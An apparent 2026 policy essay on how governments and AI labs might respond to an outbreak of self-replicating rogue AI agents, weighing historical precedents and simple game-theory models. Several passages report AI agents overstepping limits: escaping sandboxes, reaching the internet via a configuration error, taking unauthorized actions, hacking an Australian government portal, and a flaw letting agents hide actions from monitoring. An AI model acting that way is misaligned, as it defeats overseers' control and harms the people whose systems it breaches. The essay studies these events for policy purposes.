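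The ruling left open whether a written policy can put part of a computer off limits or whether this takes a technical barrier such as a password, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge researchers who test systems in good faith. Companies can still sue them, according to JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy*. In *Under Pressure* (2026), a pilot survey of security researchers and journalists, 69% said they or their employers had faced legal threats, though not necessarily under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

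### Export controls that covered the defenders

During the Arab Spring of 2011, it emerged that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. In response, Britain and France persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate export controls, to add controls related to "intrusion software" in 2013. Intrusion software gets past a computer's protections to take data or run someone else's instructions.

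The controls applied to systems for delivering and commanding such software, and to technology for developing it. But defenders develop such software too, because a working attack is the best proof that a flaw is real. Under a broad reading, a researcher would have needed an export licence before sending such a proof to a colleague abroad. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) explains that security companies also thought the definition covered some of their protective products, which monitor other programs by changing how those programs run.

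In May 2015 the Commerce Department published a draft rule to apply the controls in the United States. The draft received almost 300 comments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021). Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, warned that the wording was vague and would damage American cyber-defence companies. The department withdrew the draft.

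Japan had already adopted the controls, and Hewlett-Packard stopped sponsoring a Tokyo contest in which hackers demonstrate flaws in phones. According to SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*, the company blamed the difficulty of getting licences in real time and had reportedly spent more than $1 million studying the rules. In *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12): PWN2OWN Mobile first casualty of Wassenaar*, Ruiu (2015), who organized the contest, called this the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording. He told Threatpost that the contest would go ahead with another sponsor. Losing one sponsor is a modest harm, and the draft that alarmed American researchers never took effect.

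Public comments exposed the problem within two months, but by then 41 countries had to agree on the fix. American negotiators failed to change the international text in 2016 and succeeded in December 2017. The new version exempts technology exchanged to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. The United States published its own rule in 2021, eight years after the original agreement.

### A law aimed at websites

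On 11 April 2018 President Trump signed FOSTA, a law meant to fight sex trafficking, in which children, or adults who have been forced or tricked, sell sex. The law made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. It targeted websites because they were easier to find than the traffickers who advertised on them. But federal authorities could already act against websites under older laws, and had done so five days earlier when they seized Backpage, the largest American website for buying and selling sex.

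GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) found that prosecutors brought at least 11 cases against people who controlled such sites between 2014 and 2020, only one of which used FOSTA's new offence. By March 2021 no court had awarded a victim damages or restitution under that part of the law. Prosecutors told GAO that the law was still new and that older laws on racketeering and money laundering worked well.

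Many sites moved abroad, their users scattered, and investigators had more trouble gathering evidence. GAO could not separate FOSTA's effect from that of the Backpage seizure. Still, officials had reason to expect users to move elsewhere, because Backpage had become the market leader only after Craigslist closed its "adult" section in 2010 under pressure from 17 state attorneys general.

FOSTA may have deterred illegal activity without many prosecutions, and GAO's Gretta Goodwin told Filter that calling it useless after three years "may be premature." But it also deterred lawful activity. Craigslist closed its entire personal ads section in March 2018, before Trump signed the bill. A lawyer challenging FOSTA argued in Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021) that its limits on speech were unjustified when prosecutors could already use other laws. In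 2023 a federal appeals court upheld FOSTA but read it narrowly, as covering people who aid or abet prostitution.

### Sanctions on software that nobody controlled

In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot trace it. North Korean hackers had used it to launder more than $455 million. US sanctions law lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest. But in 2020 the developers of Tornado Cash had given up the ability to change its core programs, so nobody could shut them down or exclude a user.

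The sanctions on Tornado Cash required Americans who wanted privacy for lawful reasons to stop using the software, but thieves could continue. One of these Americans had used it to donate to Ukraine without exposing his other transactions. People with money still in Tornado Cash needed a government licence to withdraw it. Someone mocked the sanctions by using it to send small sums to celebrities, who could not refuse the money and had technically received forbidden funds.

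In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that programs nobody can own or control are not property, so the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning them. The judges acknowledged that the 1977 sanctions law fitted such software poorly, but said that updating it was Congress's job. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Officials who tried to sanction a self-sustaining agent might face the same argument, although a person may still own the servers or wallets it uses.

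The sanctions also relied on a national emergency over foreign hacking that President Obama had declared in April 2015 and that presidents have kept renewing. President Trump's 2021 order on checking cloud customers relies on the same declaration. A temporary power can become permanent this way without anybody deciding that it should, because renewing an emergency takes one signature, whereas a president who let it end would have to explain why hacking was no longer urgent.

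### Why the Tylenol rule worked

Hurried rules can also succeed. In 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of the painkiller Tylenol that somebody had laced with cyanide. Johnson & Johnson recalled about 31 million bottles nationwide. On 5 November, about five weeks after the first deaths, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required tamper-resistant packaging for most medicines sold without a prescription. Manufacturers could choose the method, such as a seal or a plastic band, as long as customers could see if somebody had opened the package.

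The FDA could act quickly because it already regulated medicine packaging and factories already knew how to make seals. Manufacturers also wanted a national rule because Tylenol's sales had collapsed and local governments had begun to write their own requirements. The rule dealt with only one weakness, that anyone could open and close a package without leaving a trace, so it worked even though the police have never identified the poisoner.

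In 1986 a woman in New York State died from a poisoned Tylenol capsule despite the new packaging. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling the capsules over the counter, and the FDA later tightened its rules for capsules. The original packaging rule was too weak, but it had done little harm by the time officials learned this.

The recall, by contrast, was blunt, covering the whole country although all the deaths were in one area. Nobody worried that it would become permanent, because the company lost money every day that Tylenol was off the shelves. Officials would often lack this incentive to lift emergency limits on AI agents, because they would not bear the losses themselves.

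### Likely mistakes after an AI outbreak

An outbreak would tempt officials to make all four mistakes. The measures below are hypothetical, but each resembles one of the cases above.

| Hurried measure | Whom it could hurt | Narrower version |
|---|---|---|
| Ban software that lets an AI system copy itself | Researchers who test for replication, and cloud companies whose systems start extra copies of a program at busy times | Ban installing copies on machines without their owners' permission |
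| Require export licences for captured agents and their tools | Defenders in different countries who need to compare samples | Exempt incident response, as the Wassenaar controls now do |
| Fine the company whose model the agents use | Developers who did not launch the agents, and companies that admit to an incident | Fine companies that skip required precautions or hide incidents |
| Check the identity of everyone who rents a server, with no end date | Small customers who rent ordinary machines | Check only customers who rent powerful machines, and make the rule expire |

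The most likely error is probably a rule that hinders defenders, because the tools for studying a replicating agent look much like the tools for building one. The first measure in the table could make both the Palisade and Toronto experiments illegal. Officials in a hurry might also skip the kind of public comment process that exposed the Wassenaar problem.

Existing law could also hinder a response. Suppose a volunteer finds agents on thousands of strangers' TV boxes and deletes them remotely. Unlike Van Buren, who had a login, the volunteer has no permission to use the boxes at all. The Justice Department's policy protects people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, but it is unclear whether deleting an agent counts. An owner whose TV stopped working could sue as well.

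A large fine on the visible company could backfire if it taught other companies to keep quiet. The public learned who had attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI disclosed it. The Commerce Department already used a poorly suited power against a visible company in June 2026, when it applied export rules to Anthropic's models. A hurried response can also do damage when its aim is right. Hurried patching may have caused some of the outages in November.

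### Expiry dates, investigators and advance powers

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a rule, but they may simply renew it. The Patriot Act of 2001 included 16 surveillance powers that were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress briefly extended the deadline, then made 14 of the powers permanent. It kept an expiry date on the power to demand business records, which the National Security Agency used to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. When that power came up for renewal in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden exposed the programme, Congress banned the bulk collection. An expiry date seems to work best when new evidence has come out before the deadline.

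Independent investigators could supply that evidence, but usually too late to inform the first rule. The commission on Three Mile Island took about six months to report. After an AI outbreak, investigators might need longer than that to find out who launched the agents. They could help sooner by publishing urgent findings during the investigation, as American air crash investigators do, and by reporting before any emergency rule came up for renewal.

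Governments avoid much of this delay when they draft powers in advance. In December 2016, a change to the federal rules of criminal procedure let a single judge authorize searches of hacked computers in many parts of the country. Senator Ron Wyden and others objected that this would let the government hack huge numbers of innocent people's machines. In April 2021, about six weeks after Microsoft disclosed attacks on its email servers, the FBI used a warrant to delete the attackers' back doors from hundreds of computers without asking the owners. It did not patch the servers or remove other malware.

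That power is a promising model for clearing agents from private machines, because critics could debate it before the emergency and the FBI still had to persuade a judge. But officials may use a power drafted in advance for other purposes, and it may not cover the emergency if its drafters misjudge the threat. The AI Kill Switch Act, for instance, would probably not have covered the incident its sponsors cited, even though they wrote it afterwards.

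### When a blunt rule is worth the cost

These remedies mostly favour patience, but waiting is expensive if an outbreak is growing quickly. Suppose agents have infected 1,000 machines, the number doubles every week and cleaning each machine costs $100. Officials could impose a blunt rule after two weeks, which would stop the spread but cost legitimate users $10 million a week. Or they could wait until week ten for a precise rule that would stop the spread and cost those users almost nothing.

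If officials wait, about a million machines are infected by week ten and the clean-up costs $102 million. If they impose the blunt rule and replace it with the precise one in week ten, the eight weeks of disruption cost $80 million and the clean-up costs $0.4 million. The blunt rule is cheaper, and it would still be cheaper, at about $86 million in total, if it only lengthened the doubling time to two weeks.

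But if the agents were doubling only every two weeks to begin with, waiting would cost $3.2 million, so the blunt rule would be a very expensive mistake. In the first days of an outbreak, officials might not know which rate they were facing.

The blunt rule also loses its advantage if nobody ends it. At $10 million a week, it would cost $520 million in a year, about five times the cost of waiting even in the fast outbreak. Officials who expect rapid growth therefore have good reason to act before they know exactly what to prohibit, provided the rule lapses within weeks unless they can show it is still needed.

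## Would an outbreak lead to restraint or to a defensive AI build-up?

An emergency rule would give governments and developers time, and they would have to decide how to use it. Some would argue that the outbreak was evidence that developers cannot control what they build, so they should slow down until they can. Others would argue that no human team can keep up with agents that change their methods within hours, so defenders need more capable AI and developers should build it faster.

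The arguments for restraint and for a defensive build-up both have gaps. Halting training would not remove agents that were already loose, and rushing to build better defences would mean training and testing more capable models in environments like the ones OpenAI's agents escaped from in 2026. The two arguments are compatible, and many of the most influential people in AI accepted both that year.

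### The Sputnik precedent

The best-known case of public alarm turning into investment began on 4 October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Rear Admiral Rawson Bennett, head of the US Navy's research office, dismissed it as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch". Most Americans had paid little attention to earlier Soviet advances, including a long-range missile test that August. But they could see that a country able to put a satellite into orbit might soon be able to hit them with a nuclear warhead.

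Within a year of Sputnik's launch, the United States had created NASA and the Defense Department research agency that later founded the first computer emergency response team. Congress had also passed the National Defense Education Act, worth about $1 billion over four years. By 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget was about three times its level before Sputnik.

The build-up continued even after one of the fears behind it proved false. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. In 1961 American intelligence concluded that the United States was ahead, but his administration still ordered about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Restraint came later, with a 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit.

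Sputnik was a rival's success, so the natural response was to match it. An outbreak would be somebody's failure, and if the agents had escaped from an American company's tests, it would be fairly easy to argue for restraint. But if they ran on a Chinese model, American officials might respond much as they did to Sputnik, even if an American had launched the agents.

### What developers held back

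After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work for a while.

| Announced | Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of that training | Until 28 August |
| End of August | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and riskier training environments | Several weeks for most of the training |
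| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next leading model | At least six weeks, until January |

None of these measures stopped a company's work altogether. OpenAI stressed that its August step, which concerned reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding the behaviour its developer wants), was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the step to the breach and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which uses an estimated 20% more computing power for the monitored activity.

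In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Because OpenAI's agents found these weaknesses, the pause also supported the case for capable AI.

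Outsiders could not confirm that it was safe to resume. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified this.

Anthropic paused its outside tests after finding its own three break-ins, and briefly stopped its in-house cyber tests too, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the time Anthropic announced this in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

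Anthropic's November delay was longer and affected pre-training, the early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. Anthropic said no incident had prompted the delay. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research continued and that the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

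Mathur puts the leading American companies a few months apart and Chinese models six to 12 months behind American ones. A company with a three-month lead over its nearest rival would give up half of that lead in six weeks, but at most about a quarter of its lead over Chinese models.

Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after the largest stock market debut on record, which raised $81 billion according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Having that money may have made caution easier, but the delay also risked disappointing new shareholders.

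### Calls for everyone to slow down

Both companies wanted their rivals to slow down too. They endorsed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, within hours of its publication, and some people in the industry credited the letter with the summer's pauses, Fortune (2026) reported on 2 September. It may have helped, but the companies also had to explain break-ins by their own agents.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He feared that within six to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

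Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now believed an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development among companies in democracies, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments.

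On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits for AI developers based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token. Developers would not go beyond an agreed level until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that he did not specify what progress would be enough to lift the limit or who would verify it. Perplexity is also an imperfect guide to danger, since two models that predict text equally well may differ in how readily they break rules.

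### What went ahead

President Trump responded to Amodei's essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In late September, shortly before he signed the voluntary White House accord, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

On 18 November, after the week of computer outages, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Jay Clayton's White House task force to ask for faster defence. They warned that "our defenses are not keeping pace" with AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America's Cyber Defenses* (2026), one of their examples was PHP, a programming language that much of the web relies on. After flaws that AI had found in PHP became public, government websites in Europe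 and elsewhere went offline.

Cantwell and Rounds also mentioned rogue AI disrupting banking services, although JPMorgan had said there was no evidence that its outage was cyber-related. They asked for faster deployment of defensive AI and strong security standards for agents. Neither requires training a more capable model, so both are compatible with Amodei's slowdown.

Representative James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, went further and wanted the government and the economy to deploy the most advanced models "faster than the attackers can deploy theirs", and to do so with every later model. Yet MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats* reports that CISA, the agency that would help smaller organizations use such tools, had about 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025. On 22 October two other House members introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act, which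 would produce voluntary standards for defensive AI, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

Private investment was far larger. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% from the year before. They had made those plans by the spring, so the July breach cannot have prompted them. An outbreak could give this existing AI build-up a new justification.

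Many of the people calling for restraint were also building AI. In one document, OpenAI described both its safety pause and its efforts to speed up research with AI. OpenAI also expected AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Amodei regarded well-built AI as one of the best defences against badly built AI, and Anthropic kept releasing new models through the autumn (Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Elon Musk responded to Amodei's September essay with "Dario is right", but his company xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its own work (Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*).

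Gizmodo (2026) accused the leading laboratories of paying "lip service" to a slowdown. That seems too harsh for companies that gave up weeks of training. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still think it foolish to slow down alone.

### Two rivals

Suppose two rival companies or countries each choose whether to hold back or build. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both build, each gets 2. If only one builds, it gets 4 and its rival gets 1. Each side gets one point more by building, whatever the other does, so both build and get 2, although both would prefer 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

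Now suppose an outbreak lowers the payoff from building by *c*, because more capable agents might escape, and raises it by *d*, because they might also protect networks. The table shows one rival's payoffs.

| Its choice | If the other holds back | If the other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Build | 4 − *c* + *d* | 2 − *c* + *d* |

Holding back is better when 3 is greater than 4 − *c* + *d*, or when 1 is greater than 2 − *c* + *d*. Both conditions simplify to *c* − *d* > 1. An outbreak that added a cost of 1.5 and a benefit of 0.3 would therefore make both sides hold back.

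If the benefit were 1 instead, the difference would be only 0.5, and both would build for a payoff of 1.5 each. The outbreak would have left them worse off without stopping them from building. An enforceable agreement to hold back would then gain each 1.5 points, compared with 1 point before the outbreak. But if *d* exceeded *c* by more than 1, each would be better off if both built than if both held back, so neither would want such an agreement.

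Anthropic's behaviour fits the example fairly well. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Firstpost). In November Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successors. Business Today reports that Anthropic, acting alone, was trying a wait of only 14 days.

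### What changes the cost and the benefit

The cost to a builder, *c*, depends on how much of the damage it has to pay for. Suppose an outbreak does damage worth 3 points, but the builder pays for only a third of it. Then *c* is 1, which is too low to make holding back the better choice even if *d* is zero. If the law made the builder pay for half, *c* would be 1.5. The AI Agent Accountability Act would help raise *c*, as would insurers that charged careless developers more.

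A company whose own agents had escaped would probably also face worse consequences, because customers and officials would be watching it. That may be one reason OpenAI stopped training more often than Anthropic did in 2026.

The defensive benefit of building a new model depends on how much it would add to the ones defenders already have. In June, Representative Andy Ogles told a hearing that about 50 large companies had received a model judged too dangerous to release publicly, so that they could fix flaws before adversaries found them (Hendrix (2026), in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Defenders can get this kind of head start only if somebody builds a better model than the attackers have.

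But defenders may now struggle more to fix flaws than to find them. Anthropic had more than 18,000 flaws to fix in its own systems, and hurried patching may have caused some of the November outages. A model that found twice as many flaws would help little if staff could not safely install the fixes. Existing models may also be good enough for much of the work, since Hugging Face investigated its breach with an open model. New models would help more if they could also test and install fixes reliably.

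### What the example leaves out

The example has only two choices, but a country could slow the training of new models and still use existing ones to defend its networks. If existing models provided the full defensive benefit, *d* would no longer be a reason to build, and holding back would be better whenever *c* exceeded 1. The argument for a build-up is therefore much stronger if defence requires the next model than if it requires wider use of existing ones.

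The benefit may also be larger if the rival builds, because more dangerous systems make better defences more valuable. Suppose *c* is 1.5, and *d* is 0.2 if the rival holds back but 1 if it builds. If the rival holds back, a side gets 3 by holding back and 2.7 by building. If the rival builds, it gets 1 by holding back and 1.5 by building. Either mutual restraint or a mutual build-up could then last, and each side's choice would depend on what it expected the other to do.

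In that situation, evaluators who could confirm that a rival had stopped would be very valuable. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised outside evaluators employee-level access. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the promise but says the companies have not fully kept it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

Real rivals also choose repeatedly. Suppose each holds back until the other builds, and then builds forever. Breaking the truce gains a rival one point now but loses it one point in every later round. Even without an outbreak, holding back is worthwhile for a rival that values each round at least half as much as the one before. But a government that expected the first country with superintelligence to gain a permanent advantage might break the truce at once, because it would expect no later rounds in which to lose points.

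### Preparing for replicators that are "here to stay"

Anthropic's advice in October to prepare for a world where replicators are "here to stay" is mostly a sensible precaution. Nearly a million machines still had the Conficker worm after six years. A hospital that planned for only one clean-up could be helpless when the replicators came back.

The same advice could also encourage normalization, because Anthropic gave it before anyone had confirmed a replicator outside a laboratory. NASA's shuttle managers started with a strict standard, but officials who expected replicators to be permanent might never set one. Anthropic also sells AI that finds security flaws, so it could profit from a permanent threat. But a month before it gave the advice, its chief executive had cited the prospect of a persistent botnet as a reason to slow down.

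In the two-rival example, believing that replicators are permanent makes building more attractive. If agents will spread no matter what a developer does, holding back seems to prevent less harm, so *c* appears smaller. A permanent threat also makes defences more valuable, so *d* appears larger. The reasoning about *c* would be wrong if the agents could switch to better models, because the pace of new releases would still affect how much damage they could do.

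Officials' spending would show which attitude they had taken. Preparing for replicators to last is prudent if officials also fund teams to remove them, regularly count infected machines and set a level of infection that triggers a larger clean-up. If they pay only for better filters and insurance, they have probably already accepted the replicators.

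## Would countries cooperate or blame one another?

Even if a country removed every rogue agent from its own machines, more could spread in from abroad. To keep them out, it would need other governments to warn it of outbreaks, share evidence and clean up their own networks. In the best-known precedent, rival governments agreed to something similar within months of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, although the Soviet Union had at first hidden the accident.

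### Chernobyl and Fukushima

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told nobody abroad. Two days later, contamination on a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometres away. Staff suspected a leak at their own plant until the mix of radioactive particles and the direction of the wind pointed to a Soviet reactor. Moscow admitted the accident that evening, after Swedish diplomats asked about it, but did not give a full account until late August.

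On 26 September, five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. One requires a country to notify others at once of a nuclear accident that could send significant radiation across its borders. The other sets out how countries ask for and provide help. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI policy, doubts that the conventions could have been adopted so fast without the IAEA. The Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to persuade it to attend a conference called by its rivals, and the agency employed nuclear experts and treaty lawyers. It had also published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, which gave the negotiators a starting point.

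The two conventions dealt only with what happens after an accident. Countries did not adopt a binding convention on reactor safety until 1994, and it left the detailed standards to each country.

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but IAEA members agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed a treaty amendment that would have pushed countries to upgrade old reactors. The United States and other countries opposed it, and in 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

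Fukushima led to fewer new treaties than Chernobyl, partly because the obvious ones, on warning and assistance, already existed. Most of the radioactive material also fell on Japan or the Pacific, so other countries suffered little direct harm. Still, the two cases suggest that governments agree much more readily to warn one another than to pay for prevention.

### Five conditions for an agreement

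The Option Space draws on these accidents and several other crises to identify five conditions that make an international agreement more likely. The scores below are judgements, where 2 means a condition is clearly met, 1 partly met and 0 hardly met.

| Condition | Chernobyl | Fukushima | AI outbreak | Reason for the AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An existing institution | 2 | 2 | 1 | National emergency response teams exchange warnings, but no body combines AI expertise with the trust of both the United States and China |
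| Clear attribution | 2 | 2 | 0 | Investigators might need months to find who launched the agents, if anyone still directs them |
| Cross-border harm | 2 | 1 | 2 | Agents can copy themselves between countries within hours |
| Aligned interests | 2 | 0 | 1 | No government wants agents it cannot control, but each wants its own AI companies to stay ahead |
| Ready solutions | 2 | 1 | 1 | Governments could copy the nuclear rules on notification, but nobody has an agreed way to prevent outbreaks |
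| Total | 10 | 6 | 5 | |

Chernobyl's perfect score is partly circular, because it is one of the cases the conditions come from. Fukushima is more informative. It scores slightly higher than an AI outbreak but produced nothing binding.

The attribution score would rise from 0 to 2 overnight if a developer admitted that the agents were its own and published its logs. Without such an admission, the outbreak might resemble COVID-19, whose origin governments still dispute. According to The Option Space, that dispute was a notable barrier to cooperation. Countries did adopt a pandemic treaty in 2025, but it took more than three years to negotiate, has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

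Interests may be harder to align than they were over the ozone layer, the most successful of these cases. Scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut the chemicals responsible. The American manufacturer DuPont had opposed limits but came to support them once it had profitable substitutes to sell. AI companies have no harmless substitute for capable agents, so limits on those agents would cost them money, though a duty to report outbreaks would cost them much less.

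### What the law would require

A government that wanted compensation or to force another country to act would first turn to the law of state responsibility. Under articles the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for breaches of international law by its own officials and by people acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. It would not normally be responsible for a private company's failed experiment. If an American company's AI agents escaped and damaged a Japanese hospital, Japan could not hold the US government responsible just because the company was American.

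In the *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that states must not knowingly allow others to use their territory to violate another state's rights. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned passing ships. If this principle were applied to an outbreak, the victim would not have to identify whoever launched the agents. It would only have to show that the country they were running in knew about them and failed to act.

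Lawyers call this a duty of due diligence, and governments disagree about whether it binds them in cyberspace. France and Germany have said it does, while the United States, Britain and Israel have doubted that such a rule exists yet. In 2015 UN members endorsed a similar but voluntary norm. When France accused Russia of cyber-espionage in July 2026, the French foreign ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* urged Russia to respect its commitments under the UN's framework, which combines existing law with such voluntary norms, which Russia can disregard without breaking the law.

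Even a binding duty would help only a little against a large outbreak. A country is at fault only if it knows about the agents and fails to take reasonable steps against them. A poor country might meet that standard and still have a million infected TV boxes. If agents were running in 60 countries, nearly every victim would also be a source, and a government that brought a claim against another would invite the same claim in return.

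Two cybercrime treaties deal with individuals. The Budapest Convention of 2001 has about 80 members, including the United States, Australia and France but not China or Russia. Members must outlaw hacking, preserve evidence at one another's request and keep a contact point open around the clock. The UN General Assembly adopted a rival convention in December 2024. China and Russia signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. It takes effect only after 40 countries ratify it, and few had by early 2026. No cybercrime treaty in force therefore binds both the United States and China.

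Both conventions define hacking as something a person does intentionally. The Budapest Convention also lets countries punish a company whose poor supervision made an offence possible, but only if someone working under the company's authority committed the offence for the company's benefit. A self-sustaining agent that no one directs or meant to release is not a person, so its actions would fall outside these rules.

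The treaties would still be useful in the first weeks. Police could investigate the outbreak as the crime of an unknown hacker and ask other member countries to preserve records before internet companies deleted them. But if the evidence later suggested that nobody had intended the attack, another country could refuse further help, arguing that there was no crime to investigate.

### An Australian portal, French freezers and a Chinese model

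Three cases from 2026 suggest how governments might behave. The Australian case had the best conditions for cooperation, since the developer was known and the governments were allies. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked several websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The portal belonged to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government reportedly learned of the intrusion only months later, and the matter came before a parliamentary hearing in October.

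If a Swedish reactor leaks, a treaty requires Sweden to tell its neighbours at once. No equivalent treaty required the United States to tell Australia about OpenAI's agents, and American officials may not have known about them either. A similar treaty for AI would therefore also need domestic laws requiring companies to report quickly to their own governments.

The French case shows how people assign blame when no one confesses. On the night of 11 October, hackers turned up the temperature in fridges and freezers at hundreds of French shops. Food spoiled and some equipment caught fire. Investigators were puzzled that nobody claimed responsibility or demanded a ransom. Some people suspected Russia. In The Korea Times' *Investigators hunt French supermarket fridge hackers, no claim of responsibility* (2026), the security specialist Ken Munro said it could easily be "kids messing around" and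 asked why a state would attack only some of France's fridges. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, raised the possibility that it was an AI laboratory's experiment and compared the attack to OpenAI's breach in Australia, according to Rediff's *Cyberattacks result in food spoilage across European supermarkets*.

Most experts saw no sign of advanced AI. N1's *Koliko je ranjiva opskrba hranom* reports that the hackers probably used ordinary methods on badly protected devices. However, the security company Claroty had used AI to reproduce known flaws in one manufacturer's controllers in 28 minutes for $6.

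On 9 November France accused Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, of the attacks on supermarket refrigerators. Attribution had taken four weeks, compared with nearly eight months for NotPetya. French agencies said they had linked the unit to the computers used in the sabotage, matched the methods to its earlier attacks and found traces of Farsi. They now counted 700 targeted sites and at least 15 fires. The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* could not establish exactly how the agencies had reached their conclusion, but it reports that Microsoft had privately reached the same one at least two weeks earlier. Traces of Farsi would be weak evidence on their own, but Microsoft's agreement makes the accusation fairly credible.

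Iran denies involvement. Similar attacks in November affected shops in ten other European countries, and The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026) reported on 25 November that no group had yet been blamed for them. The Pentagon has not confirmed that a cyberattack caused the food spoilage at shops on American military bases that summer, according to Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026). Governments facing what looked like one campaign thus differed in how far they went in assigning blame.

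France summoned Iran's ambassador, promised European sanctions and sought arrest warrants for three men, but none of these steps protects freezers from attack. Two days after the October attack, Reuters journalists found at least 4,500 of the manufacturer's control pages still exposed on the internet, though they could not tell how many were vulnerable.

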